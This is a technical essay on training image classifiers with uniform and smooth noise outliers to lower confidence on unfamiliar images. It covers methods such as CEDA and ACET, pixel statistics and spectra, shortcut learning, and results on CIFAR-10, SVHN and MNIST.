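Uniform noise has a density of 1 at every possible image, so independent random pixels could form any picture, including any chest X-ray. This is why Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, call it a "maximally uninformative out-distribution".

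For uniform noise, p_out(x) = 1 in the formula. If the labelled source never produces X-rays, p_in is zero for them, and the ideal output gives every class equal probability. The same holds for every other natural OOD image, so a perfect learner with unlimited uniform noise would not need real outliers. When a network trained on uniform noise is confident about an X-ray, the cause must be the finite number of samples or how the network generalises from them.

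The argument holds only if "never" is read strictly, because densities in 3,072 dimensions take extreme values. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that knowing the preceding pixel values confined each value in a photograph to half its range. The photographs would then have a density of about 2³⁰⁷², or 10⁹²⁵, compared with 1 for the noise. If one labelled image in a million were an X-ray filed under "frog", the density of such X-rays could still exceed that of the noise by more than 900 orders of magnitude. The ideal network would then confidently classify them as frogs, and doubling λ would not visibly change its confidence.

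The guarantee also doesn't extend to the smooth noise that Hein and colleagues used. Because of the final rescaling, that noise never includes a picture whose brightest value is 0.9. If the labelled source doesn't produce that picture either, both densities are zero, the formula becomes 0/0, and the classifier's confidence on that picture doesn't affect the loss. For this reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend outliers that cover the whole input space.

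Bitterwolf and colleagues are pessimistic about uniform noise. Because its density is constant, an ideal detector trained against it ranks images exactly as p_in, the density of the in-distribution data, does. But models that estimate p_in directly often make poor detectors. In one test by Hendrycks and colleagues, a density model trained on CIFAR-10 rated SVHN house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 test images, with an AUROC of only 0.158. Bitterwolf and colleagues also think it unreasonable to expect that learning to separate certain photographs from static will provide much information about other photographs. This objection concerns what networks learn from the data they get, so it doesn't contradict the result for an ideal detector.

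### An older use of the same idea

Statisticians used artificial uniform samples to detect anomalies well before deep learning. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005), Steinwart, Hush and Scovel called the practice a "well-known heuristic" and worked out when it is justified. They define a point as anomalous if the density of the normal data there, relative to a chosen reference distribution, is at most some level ρ. The task is to find the *level set*, the region where this density is above ρ.

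Their solution is to label the real data +1, draw artificial data from the reference distribution, label it −1 and train an ordinary two-class classifier. If h(x) is the relative density and the artificial points have ρ times the total weight of the real ones, the ideal probability of +1 is h(x)/(h(x) + ρ). This probability exceeds one half exactly where h(x) is above ρ, so thresholding it at one half gives the same detector as in the ideal predictor, with ρ in place of λ. For images whose class is certain, CEDA's all-or-nothing solution gives full confidence inside the level set and equal probability to every class outside it.

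Steinwart and colleagues also proved that, with suitable settings, a support vector machine, a classifier common at the time, approaches the ideal solution as both samples grow. They warn that the justification applies only when the artificial samples are drawn from the chosen reference distribution, and that other ways of sampling can perform badly.

One of their tests used 12 measurements of a computer's hourly network traffic, with 4,000 real training points and 10,000 artificial points drawn uniformly. Cutting each measurement's range in half divides the space into 4,096 boxes, so each box receives two or three artificial points on average. The same cut divides the space of 32 × 32 colour images into about 10⁹²⁵ boxes. Hein and colleagues trained for 100 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, which uses 5 million noise images at λ = 1, so almost all of these boxes receive none.

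### Finite samples in two dimensions

Sparse outliers can leave a network overconfident even when the data has only two dimensions. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on two clusters of points and 100 outliers spread over a 100-by-100 square. The network remained overconfident in areas near the clusters. When they instead drew the 100 outliers from a 40-by-40 square around the clusters, confidence was high only on the clusters and low elsewhere in the larger square. They expected that enough outliers from the larger square would give the same result, but concluded that outliers close to the labelled data are more efficient.

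Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a limit to that advice. When they placed outliers in a tight band around two similar clusters and trained with uniform cross-entropy, many points far from the clusters got high confidence. A "none" class handled the same points correctly. When they spread the outliers over the whole square instead, both losses worked and neither was clearly better.

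The two experiments are consistent if low confidence extends only some distance beyond the outliers, in directions that depend on the network and the loss. Vernekar and colleagues accordingly regard training on randomly sampled outliers as feasible only where a finite sample can roughly represent the whole region outside the classes. Uniform noise cannot represent that region for images, so its effect on an X-ray depends on which features the network uses to recognise the noise. Hendrycks and colleagues found in text experiments that when outliers differed from the labelled data in some easily learned way, the network could satisfy the loss using that difference alone and became a weaker detector.

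## Why noise is easy to tell from photographs

A network can recognise unblurred noise just by measuring how much neighbouring pixels differ. Adjacent pixels in a photograph usually show the same surface, so their values are close, whereas in unblurred noise they are unrelated. Blurring the noise makes this cue much less useful but leaves other simple ones, and the network can use any of them without learning what a cat or a truck looks like.

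### One statistic for unblurred noise

Each of the 32 rows in one colour channel of a 32 × 32 image has 31 pairs of horizontally adjacent pixels, for a total of 992 pairs. The statistic is the mean squared difference between the two pixels in a pair, across these pairs.

In uniform noise, the two pixels are independent and each has a variance of 1/12, so their expected squared difference is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, or about 0.167. The average for a single noise image stays very close to this value. The squared difference of one pair has a variance of 7/180, and two pairs that share a pixel have a covariance of 1/180. An image has 992 pairs and 960 such overlaps, so the variance of the average is (992 × 7/180 + 2 × 960 × 1/180)/992², which gives a standard error of 0.0071.

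For CIFAR-10, the value can be estimated from the frequency spectrum. *Flicker-DDPM* (Mao and Li, 2026) averaged the spectrum over all 50,000 training images and found that the power (squared strength) of a pattern that repeats k times across the image falls as k^−2.70. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) supports this figure by ranking the independent components of variation in CIFAR-10 by size and finding that size falls as rank^−1.35. The number of patterns with frequencies up to k grows as k², so the first exponent should be twice the second, which matches the measurements.

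Taking differences between horizontal neighbours multiplies the power of a pattern that repeats h times across the image by 4 sin²(πh/32). This factor averages about 0.28 over all patterns, weighted by Mao and Li's power law. The pixel values of CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of 0.247, according to teaching material from Virtual Labs, and so a variance of 0.061. Multiplying this variance by 0.28 gives an average squared difference between neighbours of about 0.017. The true average is probably lower, because part of the variance comes from differences in overall brightness between photographs, which don't affect the differences between neighbours.

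Uniform noise is therefore at 0.167 and the average photograph at 0.017 or less, a gap of about 21 standard errors.

The standard errors measure how much noise images vary, and photographs vary far more. Neighbouring pixels in a close-up of gravel differ greatly, and a one-pixel checkerboard reaches the maximum of 1. Still, a threshold of 0.14 catches practically all uniform noise, and a photograph exceeds it only if its neighbouring pixels typically differ by more than 0.37, over a third of the full brightness range.

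Faint Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, has a mean squared difference between neighboring pixels of only 0.005, which is lower than the estimate for photographs. Dividing by the mean squared difference between pixels anywhere in the image corrects for the low contrast. *Why are images smooth?* (2014) calls these two quantities local and global discrepancy, and treats a low ratio of local to global as a sign of smoothness. The ratio is about 1 for any noise with independent pixels, whatever its contrast, and for images with permuted pixels. For CIFAR-10, the power law gives a ratio of about 0.14.

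### How a network can compute it

A convolutional filter computes the same weighted sum at every position in an image. A filter with weights of −1 and +1 on two adjacent pixels gives their difference, so squaring and averaging its outputs gives the mean squared difference between adjacent pixels. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, analyse networks with this structure, which apply one convolution, square the results and average them over the whole image. With wave-shaped filters, such a network measures an image's power at chosen frequencies. They show that ReLU also works in place of squaring.

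With a ReLU, one filter is enough to tell noise from photographs. The ReLU sets downward steps to zero and keeps upward ones. Its average output is 1/6 for uniform noise, with a standard error of about 0.004, and at most about 0.065 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit holds because the average step size cannot exceed the square root of the mean squared step, √0.017 ≈ 0.13, and upward steps contribute about half of that average.

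A few more weights can turn this average into low confidence. In one possible solution, a later unit subtracts 0.12 from the average and applies a ReLU. The result is 0 for most photographs and about 0.047 for uniform noise. The next layer then subtracts 1,000 times this value from every unit that collects evidence for a class. This leaves most photographs unaffected. For noise, it subtracts about 47 from each of these units, and their ReLUs output zero. No class then has any evidence in its favour, so the scores can all be equal.

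Training doesn't have to find a special filter, because some of the random filters in a new network already respond more strongly to static than to photographs. A filter does this when its weights happen to add up to about zero, since the similar neighbouring values in a photograph then nearly cancel out. Later layers can use such filters. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) found that the random filters, taken together, respond about equally to all frequencies, so on average they respond as strongly to a photograph as to static of the same brightness and contrast. Deep networks also performed almost as well on CIFAR-10 when their first layer stayed frozen at its random values as when it was trained.

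When Chowers and Weiss trained the first layer, its filters became most sensitive to intermediate frequencies. Training with random labels instead of the correct ones produced nearly the same sensitivities (the two profiles had a correlation of 0.90 on CIFAR-10). The first layer therefore seems to adapt mainly to how pixels vary together, and hardly at all to the classes.

### Why samples never reach photographs

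Uniform noise can in principle produce any photograph, and the argument about the ideal predictor depends on this. In practice it never produces anything close to one. For all 992 horizontal pairs of pixels in one channel to differ by less than 0.1, each new pixel along a row must fall within 0.1 of the previous one. That interval is at most 0.2 long, and shorter near black or white. The chance is therefore at most 0.2⁹⁹², or about 10⁻⁶⁹³, for one channel and about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰ for all three colour channels together.

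Real photographs contain some larger steps at the outlines of objects, so suppose that any 99 of the 992 pairs, about a tenth, may differ by any amount. There are about 10¹³⁸ ways to choose these pairs, but the other 893 must still be close. The chance that a noise image meets this looser condition is still below 10⁻⁴⁸⁵. A CEDA run on CIFAR-10 uses about 5 million noise images, so in practice none of them is even roughly as smooth as a photograph.

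Noise differs from photographs in how its pixel values are arranged. Pixel-by-pixel distance hardly reveals this gap. With the CIFAR-10 figures above, the root-mean-square difference is about 0.35 between two random photographs and 0.38 between a photograph and a uniform noise image.

### The spectrum after blurring

Smooth noise is harder to recognise, because blurring and rescaling bring the differences between neighbouring pixels into the range found in photographs. But its frequency spectrum still has a different shape from that of a photograph.

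Natural images have a power-law spectrum. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (Randono, 2025) traces this finding to publications from 1987. The exponent varies between image collections. Randono found about −3 for greyscale photographs of 96 × 96 pixels, while *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports about −2 for patches from a well-known set of outdoor scenes. Whatever the exponent, halving the size of a pattern divides its power by a constant factor, which is 6.5 for CIFAR-10.

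A Gaussian blur reduces the power of unfiltered noise slowly at first and then extremely fast, rather than by such a constant factor. The table compares photographs with blurred noise, setting the power of a pattern as wide as the image to 1. The photograph column follows Mao and Li's power law, and s is the blur width in pixels.

| Pattern repeats every | CIFAR-10 photographs | Smooth noise, s = 1 | Smooth noise, s = 2.5 |
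|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 pixels | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 8 pixels | 0.024 | 0.56 | 0.027 |
| 4 pixels | 0.0036 | 0.088 | 0.0000003 |
| 2 pixels | 0.0006 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |

At a blur width of s = 1, noise has about 24 times as much power as photographs in patterns of 4 and 8 pixels, but only a tenth as much in the finest patterns. At s = 2.5, it matches the photographs at 8 pixels but has almost no power in finer patterns. No single blur width matches the photographs at every pattern size in the column.

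A network can exploit this with two or three filters tuned to different pattern sizes. The missing fine detail is probably the most reliable cue, because even a small image contains hundreds of fine patterns to average over. It contains only a handful of patterns as wide as itself, so their measured power varies a lot from one image to the next.

The same mismatch appears in the correlation between distant pixels. Chowers and Weiss found that it was still above 0.5 in CIFAR-10 at a distance of 10 pixels. In smooth noise at s = 2.5 it is 0.02. (Differences in overall brightness between photographs probably contribute to the CIFAR-10 figure, so within a single photograph the correlation would be lower.)

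### Edges, sparse responses and phase

Photographs also have outlines, which smooth noise lacks. In the 1990s the physicist Daniel Ruderman explained the power law with a model in which randomly placed objects can cover one another. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes how he separated the squared differences between pixels on the same object from those between pixels on different objects. In the model's images, most neighbouring pixels are on the same object and differ very little, but the few pairs that straddle an outline can differ a lot.

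Filters therefore give *sparse* responses to photographs, meaning that most are close to zero and a few are very large. In an image that is flat except for one vertical outline from top to bottom, the difference filter responds at 32 of the 992 positions, and each response is 5.6 times the root-mean-square response. In smooth noise, the differences between neighbours roughly follow a bell curve, where a value that extreme occurs about once in 40 million pairs. A filter followed by a ReLU with a suitable threshold would respond to the outline and almost never to smooth noise.

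*The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (2014) tested this with two filters tuned to perpendicular patterns. Over a whole photograph, the distribution of each filter's responses had heavy tails, and in many places the two filters' responses were correlated. Noise with the same spectrum as the photograph usually had lower correlations, so this structure doesn't come from the spectrum.

The noise lacks the aligned *phases* of photographs. A pattern's phase is the position of its light and dark bands, and a sharp edge requires patterns of many sizes to change from dark to light in the same place. Giving every pattern in a photograph a random position leaves the photograph's spectrum intact but destroys its edges. Torralba and Weiss compare CIFAR-10 with fractal noise, which has a power-law spectrum and random phases, and find that the power at different frequencies varies in much the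 same way in both. Replacing the Gaussian blur with a better-matched spectrum would therefore remove one cue for telling noise from photographs but leave another, the edges.

### Photographs of unknown things share these cues

A chest X-ray or a photograph of a classroom also has similar neighbouring pixels, some fine detail and sharp outlines. *Gradient Distribution Priors for Biomedical Image Processing* (2014) measured how the sizes of local brightness changes are distributed in natural scenes, including buildings, birds and flowers. More than 95% of the images were very close to the average distribution. A feature that varies so little between a bird and a building can hardly identify a building as unknown to a network trained on birds. (X-rays may differ more, since they come from a different kind of imaging.)

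*CSI* (2020), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, tested how far the neighbour statistic alone can go. The score for an image is how far its total squared neighbour difference lies from the average over the CIFAR-10 training images, in either direction. No neural network is involved. The AUROC was:

| Images to separate from CIFAR-10 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.859 |
| LSUN scenes, standard resized version | 0.957 |
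| ImageNet, standard resized version | 0.905 |
| LSUN scenes, resized correctly | 0.441 |
| ImageNet, resized correctly | 0.528 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.521 |

The two standard versions score well because faulty resizing left artificial noise in them. With correct resizing, both scores fall to around chance. Among the collections in the table without resizing faults, SVHN is the only one the statistic separates well.

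Training on smooth noise helped on the same collection, SVHN. In the experiments of Hein and colleagues, CEDA raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 network from 0.850 to 0.978 on SVHN, but changed it by less than 0.01 on CIFAR-100, LSUN classrooms and a subset of ImageNet. The network may have learned a cue related to smoothness, which would help on SVHN perhaps because many house-number photographs are blurry. But the comparison covers only four collections, and the two papers used different LSUN and ImageNet images.

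Low-level properties also influence detectors trained without noise outliers. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) plotted several OOD scores against each image's compressed PNG file size, a rough measure of its complexity. Every score except the paper's own depended strongly on file size.

Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, looked for the layer of a trained classifier whose outputs best separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They averaged each channel over the whole image and trained a detector on these averages. The best layer was always an early one, and in a CIFAR-10 network it was the same layer for four different OOD datasets. Some of this success may come from the resizing faults, since three of the four datasets were shrunken photographs, but that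 explanation doesn't apply to the fourth, SVHN.

### What an easy cue does to learning

In all of Hein and colleagues' CEDA networks, average confidence on noise fell to that of an even split across the classes, where the noise loss is lowest. After that, more noise images of the same kind cannot lower the loss.

The labelled images still train the network, but only to separate the known classes from one another. Detecting fur may be enough to tell cats from trucks, but rejecting an unknown furry animal requires knowing more about what a cat looks like. Outliers could train the network to learn this, but noise stops helping once the network can recognise it by the differences between neighbouring pixels or the lack of edges.

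Researchers call neural networks' general tendency toward simple functions of their input *simplicity bias*. When the simple function works on the training data but fails elsewhere, they call it *shortcut learning*. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which models relied on easy features over difficult ones even when the difficult ones predicted the label better. Researchers usually attribute the bias to the training procedure or the network's architecture, but the same review describes evidence that networks with random weights already have it because of functions such as the ReLU. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also describes a preference for simple functions before training.

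The bias can be extreme. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes a 2020 test by Shah and colleagues in which every training image combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR photograph. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the networks used only the digit. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), the same work found that common remedies, such as combining several networks, helped little. Noise outliers create a similar situation, because the differences between neighbouring pixels and the absence of any known object both identify an image as noise, and the pixel differences are much easier to compute.

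*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) offers a way to estimate when a network would move on to a harder feature, by treating learning as compression. A solution's total length is the number of bits needed to describe the model, plus the number of training examples times the extra bits per example caused by its imperfect predictions. The theory predicts that a network will switch to a more complex model once there are enough examples for its better predictions to save more bits than its longer description adds. In tests on coloured digits, where colour was an easy but unreliable clue to the label, the networks switched features in the order the theory predicted.

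Suppose that recognising noise by the absence of known objects takes 10,000 more bits to describe than recognising it by neighbour differences. If the simple cue wasted 0.1 bits per image, the formula would favour the complex one after 100,000 images. But the simple cue makes almost no mistakes on noise. If it wasted a millionth of a bit per image, the switch would take 10 billion images, and if it wasted nothing, the switch would never happen. More data can remove a shortcut in the examples that Marty and colleagues study because the shortcut sometimes fails, but adding more noise of the same kind cannot do this.

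The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.764 without noise training and 0.761 with it. This makes it unlikely that this network learned to recognise noise by the absence of features such as fur and wheels. It has to learn those features anyway to classify photographs, so it could have used their absence to recognise noise with little extra learning, but its low confidence might then have extended to other images that lack them.

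Noise can be useful training material in other settings. In *contrastive learning*, a network learns without labels to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. Torralba and Weiss began their analysis from a 2021 finding by Baradad and colleagues that networks trained this way on fractal noise and other artificial images learn features that work well for recognising real objects. That task requires the network to tell noise images apart, so it has to learn features that vary among them. The noise loss instead trains the network to give the same output for every noise image.

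### Which parts have been tested

There is good evidence that neighbour differences separate unblurred noise from photographs, that CEDA lowers confidence on smooth noise to the minimum, and that networks in other experiments rely on easy features. But it is an inference that networks trained on noise outliers rely on the cues described here. Hein and colleagues report the confidence of trained networks but not which features cause it. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a classifier trained on noise-distorted images "quickly memorized this statistical pattern", but did not say how quickly or which pattern.

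Another result from Hein and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They altered smooth noise images to raise the trained CEDA network's confidence, changing each value by at most 0.3. Average confidence on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.100 to 0.985, although the altered images did not look like CIFAR-10 photographs. Changes of that size are large enough to restore the fine detail and sharp steps that blurring removes. However, deliberate alterations often fool networks whatever features they use, so the result doesn't show which cue the network relies on.

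The simplest test would be to train CIFAR-10 classifiers with fixed pools of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 noise images, and record their confidence on fresh noise every few training steps, to see how many noise images a network needs to learn low confidence on noise. If confidence fell to about 0.1 within a few hundred steps, even with a small pool, the rest of the millions of noise images in a normal run would add almost nothing. If the network needed tens of thousands of images, it would probably be learning something more complicated than differences between neighbouring pixels.

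Changing one cue at a time would show which of them matters. For example, researchers could test a CEDA network on noise with the spectrum of CIFAR-10 but random phases. High confidence on these images would suggest that the network had been relying on the spectrum. If confidence stayed low, missing edges would be a better explanation. Researchers could also test the network on photographs blurred at s = 2.5, which still show known objects but have lost most of their fine detail. They should test an ordinary network on the same photographs, because blurring alone can lower its confidence.

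A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the outputs of one layer while the rest of the network stays fixed, could test whether noise training teaches a network anything about its classes. Yunis used probes on middle layers to measure how much information the networks had retained about the neglected CIFAR photographs. For noise outliers, the probe would try to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 photographs in both an ordinary network and one trained with noise. Equal accuracy would support the view that noise adds no knowledge of the classes. If the probe did better in the noise-trained network, that network would have learned something useful about unfamiliar photographs that its confidence did not reflect.

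## What training on smooth noise does to confidence on real images

If a network recognises noise by simple cues such as smoothness, its low confidence should extend to real images that share those cues, but not much further. The best evidence comes from Hein and colleagues, who trained classifiers with smooth noise and tested them on 15 pairings of known classes and unfamiliar real images. Noise training helped a great deal in some pairings and made almost no difference in others.

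### Networks, training and test sets

The experiment has two versions with different settings. Unless stated otherwise, the figures here come from the version Hein and colleagues presented at a conference in 2019.

For MNIST they used LeNet, a small convolutional network. For SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used a ResNet, a deeper network in which some connections skip layers. They trained a network on each dataset ordinarily, with CEDA and with ACET, for 100 passes over the data each time. ACET alters each noise image to raise the network's confidence before training on it. CEDA and ACET both used λ = 1. All the networks, including the ordinary ones, had the same weight decay, which reduces overconfidence by itself and so gave noise training a stronger baseline to beat.

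Hein and colleagues tested the MNIST networks on handwritten letters, greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They tested each colour network on four of five collections: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, LSUN classrooms, and a subset of ImageNet without classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. They used none of these images as outliers in training and kept the same settings for every test collection.

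With CEDA, average confidence on fresh noise from the same generator fell to the minimum, and the AUROC was 1.000 on all four datasets. Test error on the known classes hardly changed.

### Which real images benefited

The table shows FPR95 with in-distribution images as positive, so lower values are better.

| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | CEDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.121 | 0.027 |
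| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.374 | 0.358 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.348 | 0.209 |
| SVHN | LSUN classrooms | 0.324 | 0.084 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.783 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.715 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 0.667 | 0.680 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset | 0.698 | 0.704 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.865 | 0.410 |

The contrast between image collections is greatest for the CIFAR-10 network. Of 1,000 house numbers, the ordinary network would accept 783 and the CEDA network 146. Of 1,000 CIFAR-100 photographs, the ordinary network would accept 715 and the CEDA network 720. With CEDA, the CIFAR-100 network also accepted far fewer house numbers, though still two in five, and its results on the other three collections barely changed.

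The small increases for the CIFAR-10 network don't show that noise training does harm. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020), a later study by some of the same researchers, used a set of only 300 LSUN classroom photographs. If the 2019 experiment used the same set, the rise from 0.667 to 0.680 amounts to about four photographs.

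The letters are a special case because some look exactly like digits, so a good classifier will still be confident about them. An "l", for example, can be indistinguishable from a 1 even to a human. To avoid the most obvious lookalikes, the *Supplement to "Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions"* examines only the letters a to d. Both the ordinary network and the ACET network were still almost 100% confident about some of these images. Hein and colleagues consider these predictions justified because those letters resemble digits.

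Greyscale photographs of animals and vehicles do not resemble digits, but the ordinary MNIST network still classified one as a 2 with 99.6% confidence. The ACET network's confidence on these photographs averaged about 10% and never exceeded 40.4%. Its training data included no photographs, so low confidence on noise can extend to very different images when the known classes are digits.

### Are the unfamiliar images smooth?

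Smoothness could explain why the CIFAR networks improved only on SVHN, the house-number dataset. Apart from images with resizing faults, the smoothness score in *CSI* also separated only SVHN from CIFAR-10, so a network that had learned to assign low confidence to unusually smooth images would produce this pattern.

If this is right, noise with less blur should help less on SVHN. Two other experiments from the same research group allow a rough check. In the earlier version of their experiment, Hein and colleagues used blur widths between 0.25 and 1.25 pixels instead of 1.0 to 2.5. At the narrow end, this leaves the static practically unblurred. And for an appendix to *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein trained networks with ACET around uniform noise that they had not blurred at all. For CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC on SVHN was:

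| Training noise | Method | Ordinary network | Noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | ACET | 0.958 | 0.828 |
| Blur of 0.25 to 1.25 pixels | CEDA | 0.879 | 0.910 |
| Blur of 0.25 to 1.25 pixels | ACET | 0.879 | 0.888 |
| Blur of 1.0 to 2.5 pixels | CEDA | 0.850 | 0.978 |

The noise-trained networks did better on house numbers (SVHN) when their training noise was more blurred. The supplement to the 2019 paper calls this gain small, which fits the earlier version but not the final figures. Training on unblurred noise did not even help the network with blurred noise. On permuted and blurred images, Meinke and Hein's ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.965, and the one trained around uniform noise had 0.912.

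The comparison has weaknesses. In the earlier version, the CIFAR-10 network had not fully learned its own training noise, on which CEDA still averaged 0.277 confidence, so incomplete training may partly explain the smaller gain on SVHN. The four ordinary networks used as baselines also range in AUROC on SVHN from 0.850 to 0.958, with Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 0.877. That spread is nearly as large as the gain from smooth noise, which was measured against the lowest baseline.

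In Meinke and Hein's CIFAR-100 network, however, training on unblurred noise raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.788 to 0.846, so blur can't be the whole explanation, even for SVHN's house numbers.

### Are the known classes simple?

The SVHN network improved on CIFAR-10 photographs and on images of classrooms. Smoothness cannot explain this, because neither collection is unusually smooth, but the known classes may. Digits consist of a few strokes, so a network might learn to be confident only when it detects such strokes. Recognising ten kinds of animals and vehicles requires many more features, and an unfamiliar photograph is likely to contain some of them.

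Lee and colleagues found a similar difference with outliers that a second network generated during training, so the advantage of simple classes is not specific to noise. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images, the share of LSUN scenes rejected rose from 46.3% to 98.9% for their SVHN classifier, but only from 14.0% to 39.1% for their CIFAR-10 classifier.

The blur may also matter for the SVHN network, but for a different reason. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that smooth noise was the hardest test set for most of their SVHN networks, including those trained on a huge collection of photographs as outliers. They suggest that house numbers and this noise may be "similarly smooth". If so, an SVHN network can't easily recognise smooth noise by the differences between neighbouring pixels and must learn another cue, possibly the absence of digit strokes, which classrooms also lack.

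The results with unblurred noise fit this idea. A network can recognise unblurred noise from the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it doesn't need to learn about strokes. In Meinke and Hein's SVHN network, training around such noise changed the AUROC on the four photograph collections by at most 0.012, upwards for two and downwards for two. But with the light blur of the earlier version, CEDA reduced FPR95 from 0.276 to 0.117 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.251 to 0.031 on LSUN. These relative reductions are larger than with the heavier blur of 2019, so some blur seems to be enough for SVHN. Nobody has checked whether these networks respond to missing strokes.

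### One rule for all the pairings

If the two explanations are combined, noise training should help when the unfamiliar images are smooth or the known classes are simple, and fail when both consist of varied photographs. This fits eight of the nine rows in the FPR95 table. The exception is handwritten letters, where the known classes are simple but FPR95 fell only from 0.374 to 0.358.

Hein and colleagues say more generally that confidence is harder to reduce on related tasks, where the images have more similar structure. They give MNIST with letters and CIFAR-10 with LSUN as examples. This description fits all nine rows. Letters and digits are both pen strokes on a plain background, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of the same larger collection of small photographs. But "similar" is vague enough that it can easily be interpreted to fit nine results that are already known.

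Noise training apparently led the network to use a difference between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs that ordinary training had left unused. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network did worse on house numbers than on any of the other three collections, with an FPR95 of 0.783. It should have done well on them if dissimilar images were easier for any detector to tell apart. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes a detector, based on how much a trained network would have to change to handle an image, that was also most effective when the known and unfamiliar images differed greatly in complexity.

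That difference may be the range of colours rather than smoothness. House-number photographs often show a digit on a plain background in one or two colours. Smooth noise can also have few colours, because noise made from a permuted photograph often keeps an overall tint. The CIFAR networks may have learned to give low confidence to images with few colours. Hein and colleagues did not vary smoothness, colour and complexity separately, so we cannot tell from their results which of them mattered.

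Researchers could narrow down the cause using existing networks. Some of SVHN's 26,032 test images are much sharper than others, so researchers could group them by the average difference between neighbouring pixels and compare the ordinary and CEDA networks within each group. If smoothness is the cause, CEDA should help little on the sharpest images. A similar gain in every group would point to colour, layout or something else that house numbers share.

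### Searching the neighbourhood of a noise image

CEDA trains a network only on the noise images themselves. To see how far its low confidence extends around them, Hein and colleagues used *projected gradient descent*, a search that alters an image in small steps:

1. It calculates, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's confidence.
2. It moves every value by 0.0075 in that direction.
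3. It pulls back any value that is now more than 0.3 from where it started, or outside the valid range from 0 to 1.
4. It repeats these steps, 200 times in the final tests.

This search raised the CEDA network's average confidence on CIFAR-10 to 0.985, higher than the ordinary network's average on real test photographs. In a 2019 interview, Hein said that plain noise training "does not work" because such searches always succeed.

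ACET builds the search into training. Its objective is

average of −log p_y over the labelled images + λ × average over the noise images z of the largest log(max pₖ(u)) among all images u within 0.3 of z in every pixel value.

The program alters each noise image in 40 steps, searching for a version that makes the network confident, and then trains the network to have low confidence on the result. Forty steps of 0.0075 add up to 0.3, just enough to move a value from its starting point to the limit. Because the search uses the current network, the images it finds change as the network learns. CEDA would generate such images only by chance.

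In the final test on CIFAR-10, the longer 200-step search raised the ACET network's average confidence to only 0.112. ACET also made networks somewhat less confident on *adversarial samples*, real test images that the same kind of search had altered. On MNIST, average confidence on these images was 0.854. The training had included altered noise but no altered digits.

CEDA and ACET also kept confidence low for longer when Hein and colleagues multiplied all the pixel values of a noise image by a growing factor. In the earlier version, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence on CIFAR-10 was 5.2 for the ordinary network, 15.4 for CEDA and 55.2 for ACET. But on SVHN it was 285 for CEDA and only 18.5 for ACET, so training on the neighbourhood of noise, as ACET does, does not reliably keep confidence low at larger factors.

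### How far the low confidence reaches

A failed search doesn't prove that a region contains no high-confidence images. The search needs a slope to follow, and a network's output can be flat around a noise image. Bitterwolf and colleagues encountered this on MNIST. They got better results by starting with small changes, by increasing the contrast first, and by starting from images that had already fooled other networks. Without the images from other networks, their CEDA network in particular looked much more robust than it was, although it was trained with photographs rather than noise as outliers. This casts some doubt on a 2019 result in which the CEDA network for MNIST kept its confidence near 10% after the search. The true worst case for ACET on CIFAR-10 may also be higher than 0.112.

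The protection can disappear just outside the region used in training. Meinke and Hein tested this with their networks trained around unblurred noise. Around each of 200 noise images, they searched a differently shaped region that allowed larger changes along the patterns that vary most among the training images. A search succeeded if it found an image with higher confidence than the network's median on real test images. This happened for 64.5% of the noise images with the CIFAR-10 network, 95.5% with SVHN and 96.5% with CIFAR-100, but for none with MNIST. The searched regions were large, but none contained a training or test image from the dataset.

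ACET's search can reach a photograph from a noise image only if no pixel value differs between them by more than 0.3. Pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 in CIFAR-10 and 0.17 in smooth noise. If the two are unrelated, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.30, so roughly a third of the 3,072 values in a typical photograph differ from those in a given noise image by more than the limit.

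For the CIFAR-10 network, ACET left average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, LSUN classrooms and the ImageNet subset almost unchanged, just as CEDA had. ACET greatly widened the region of low confidence around noise, but not enough to include these photographs.

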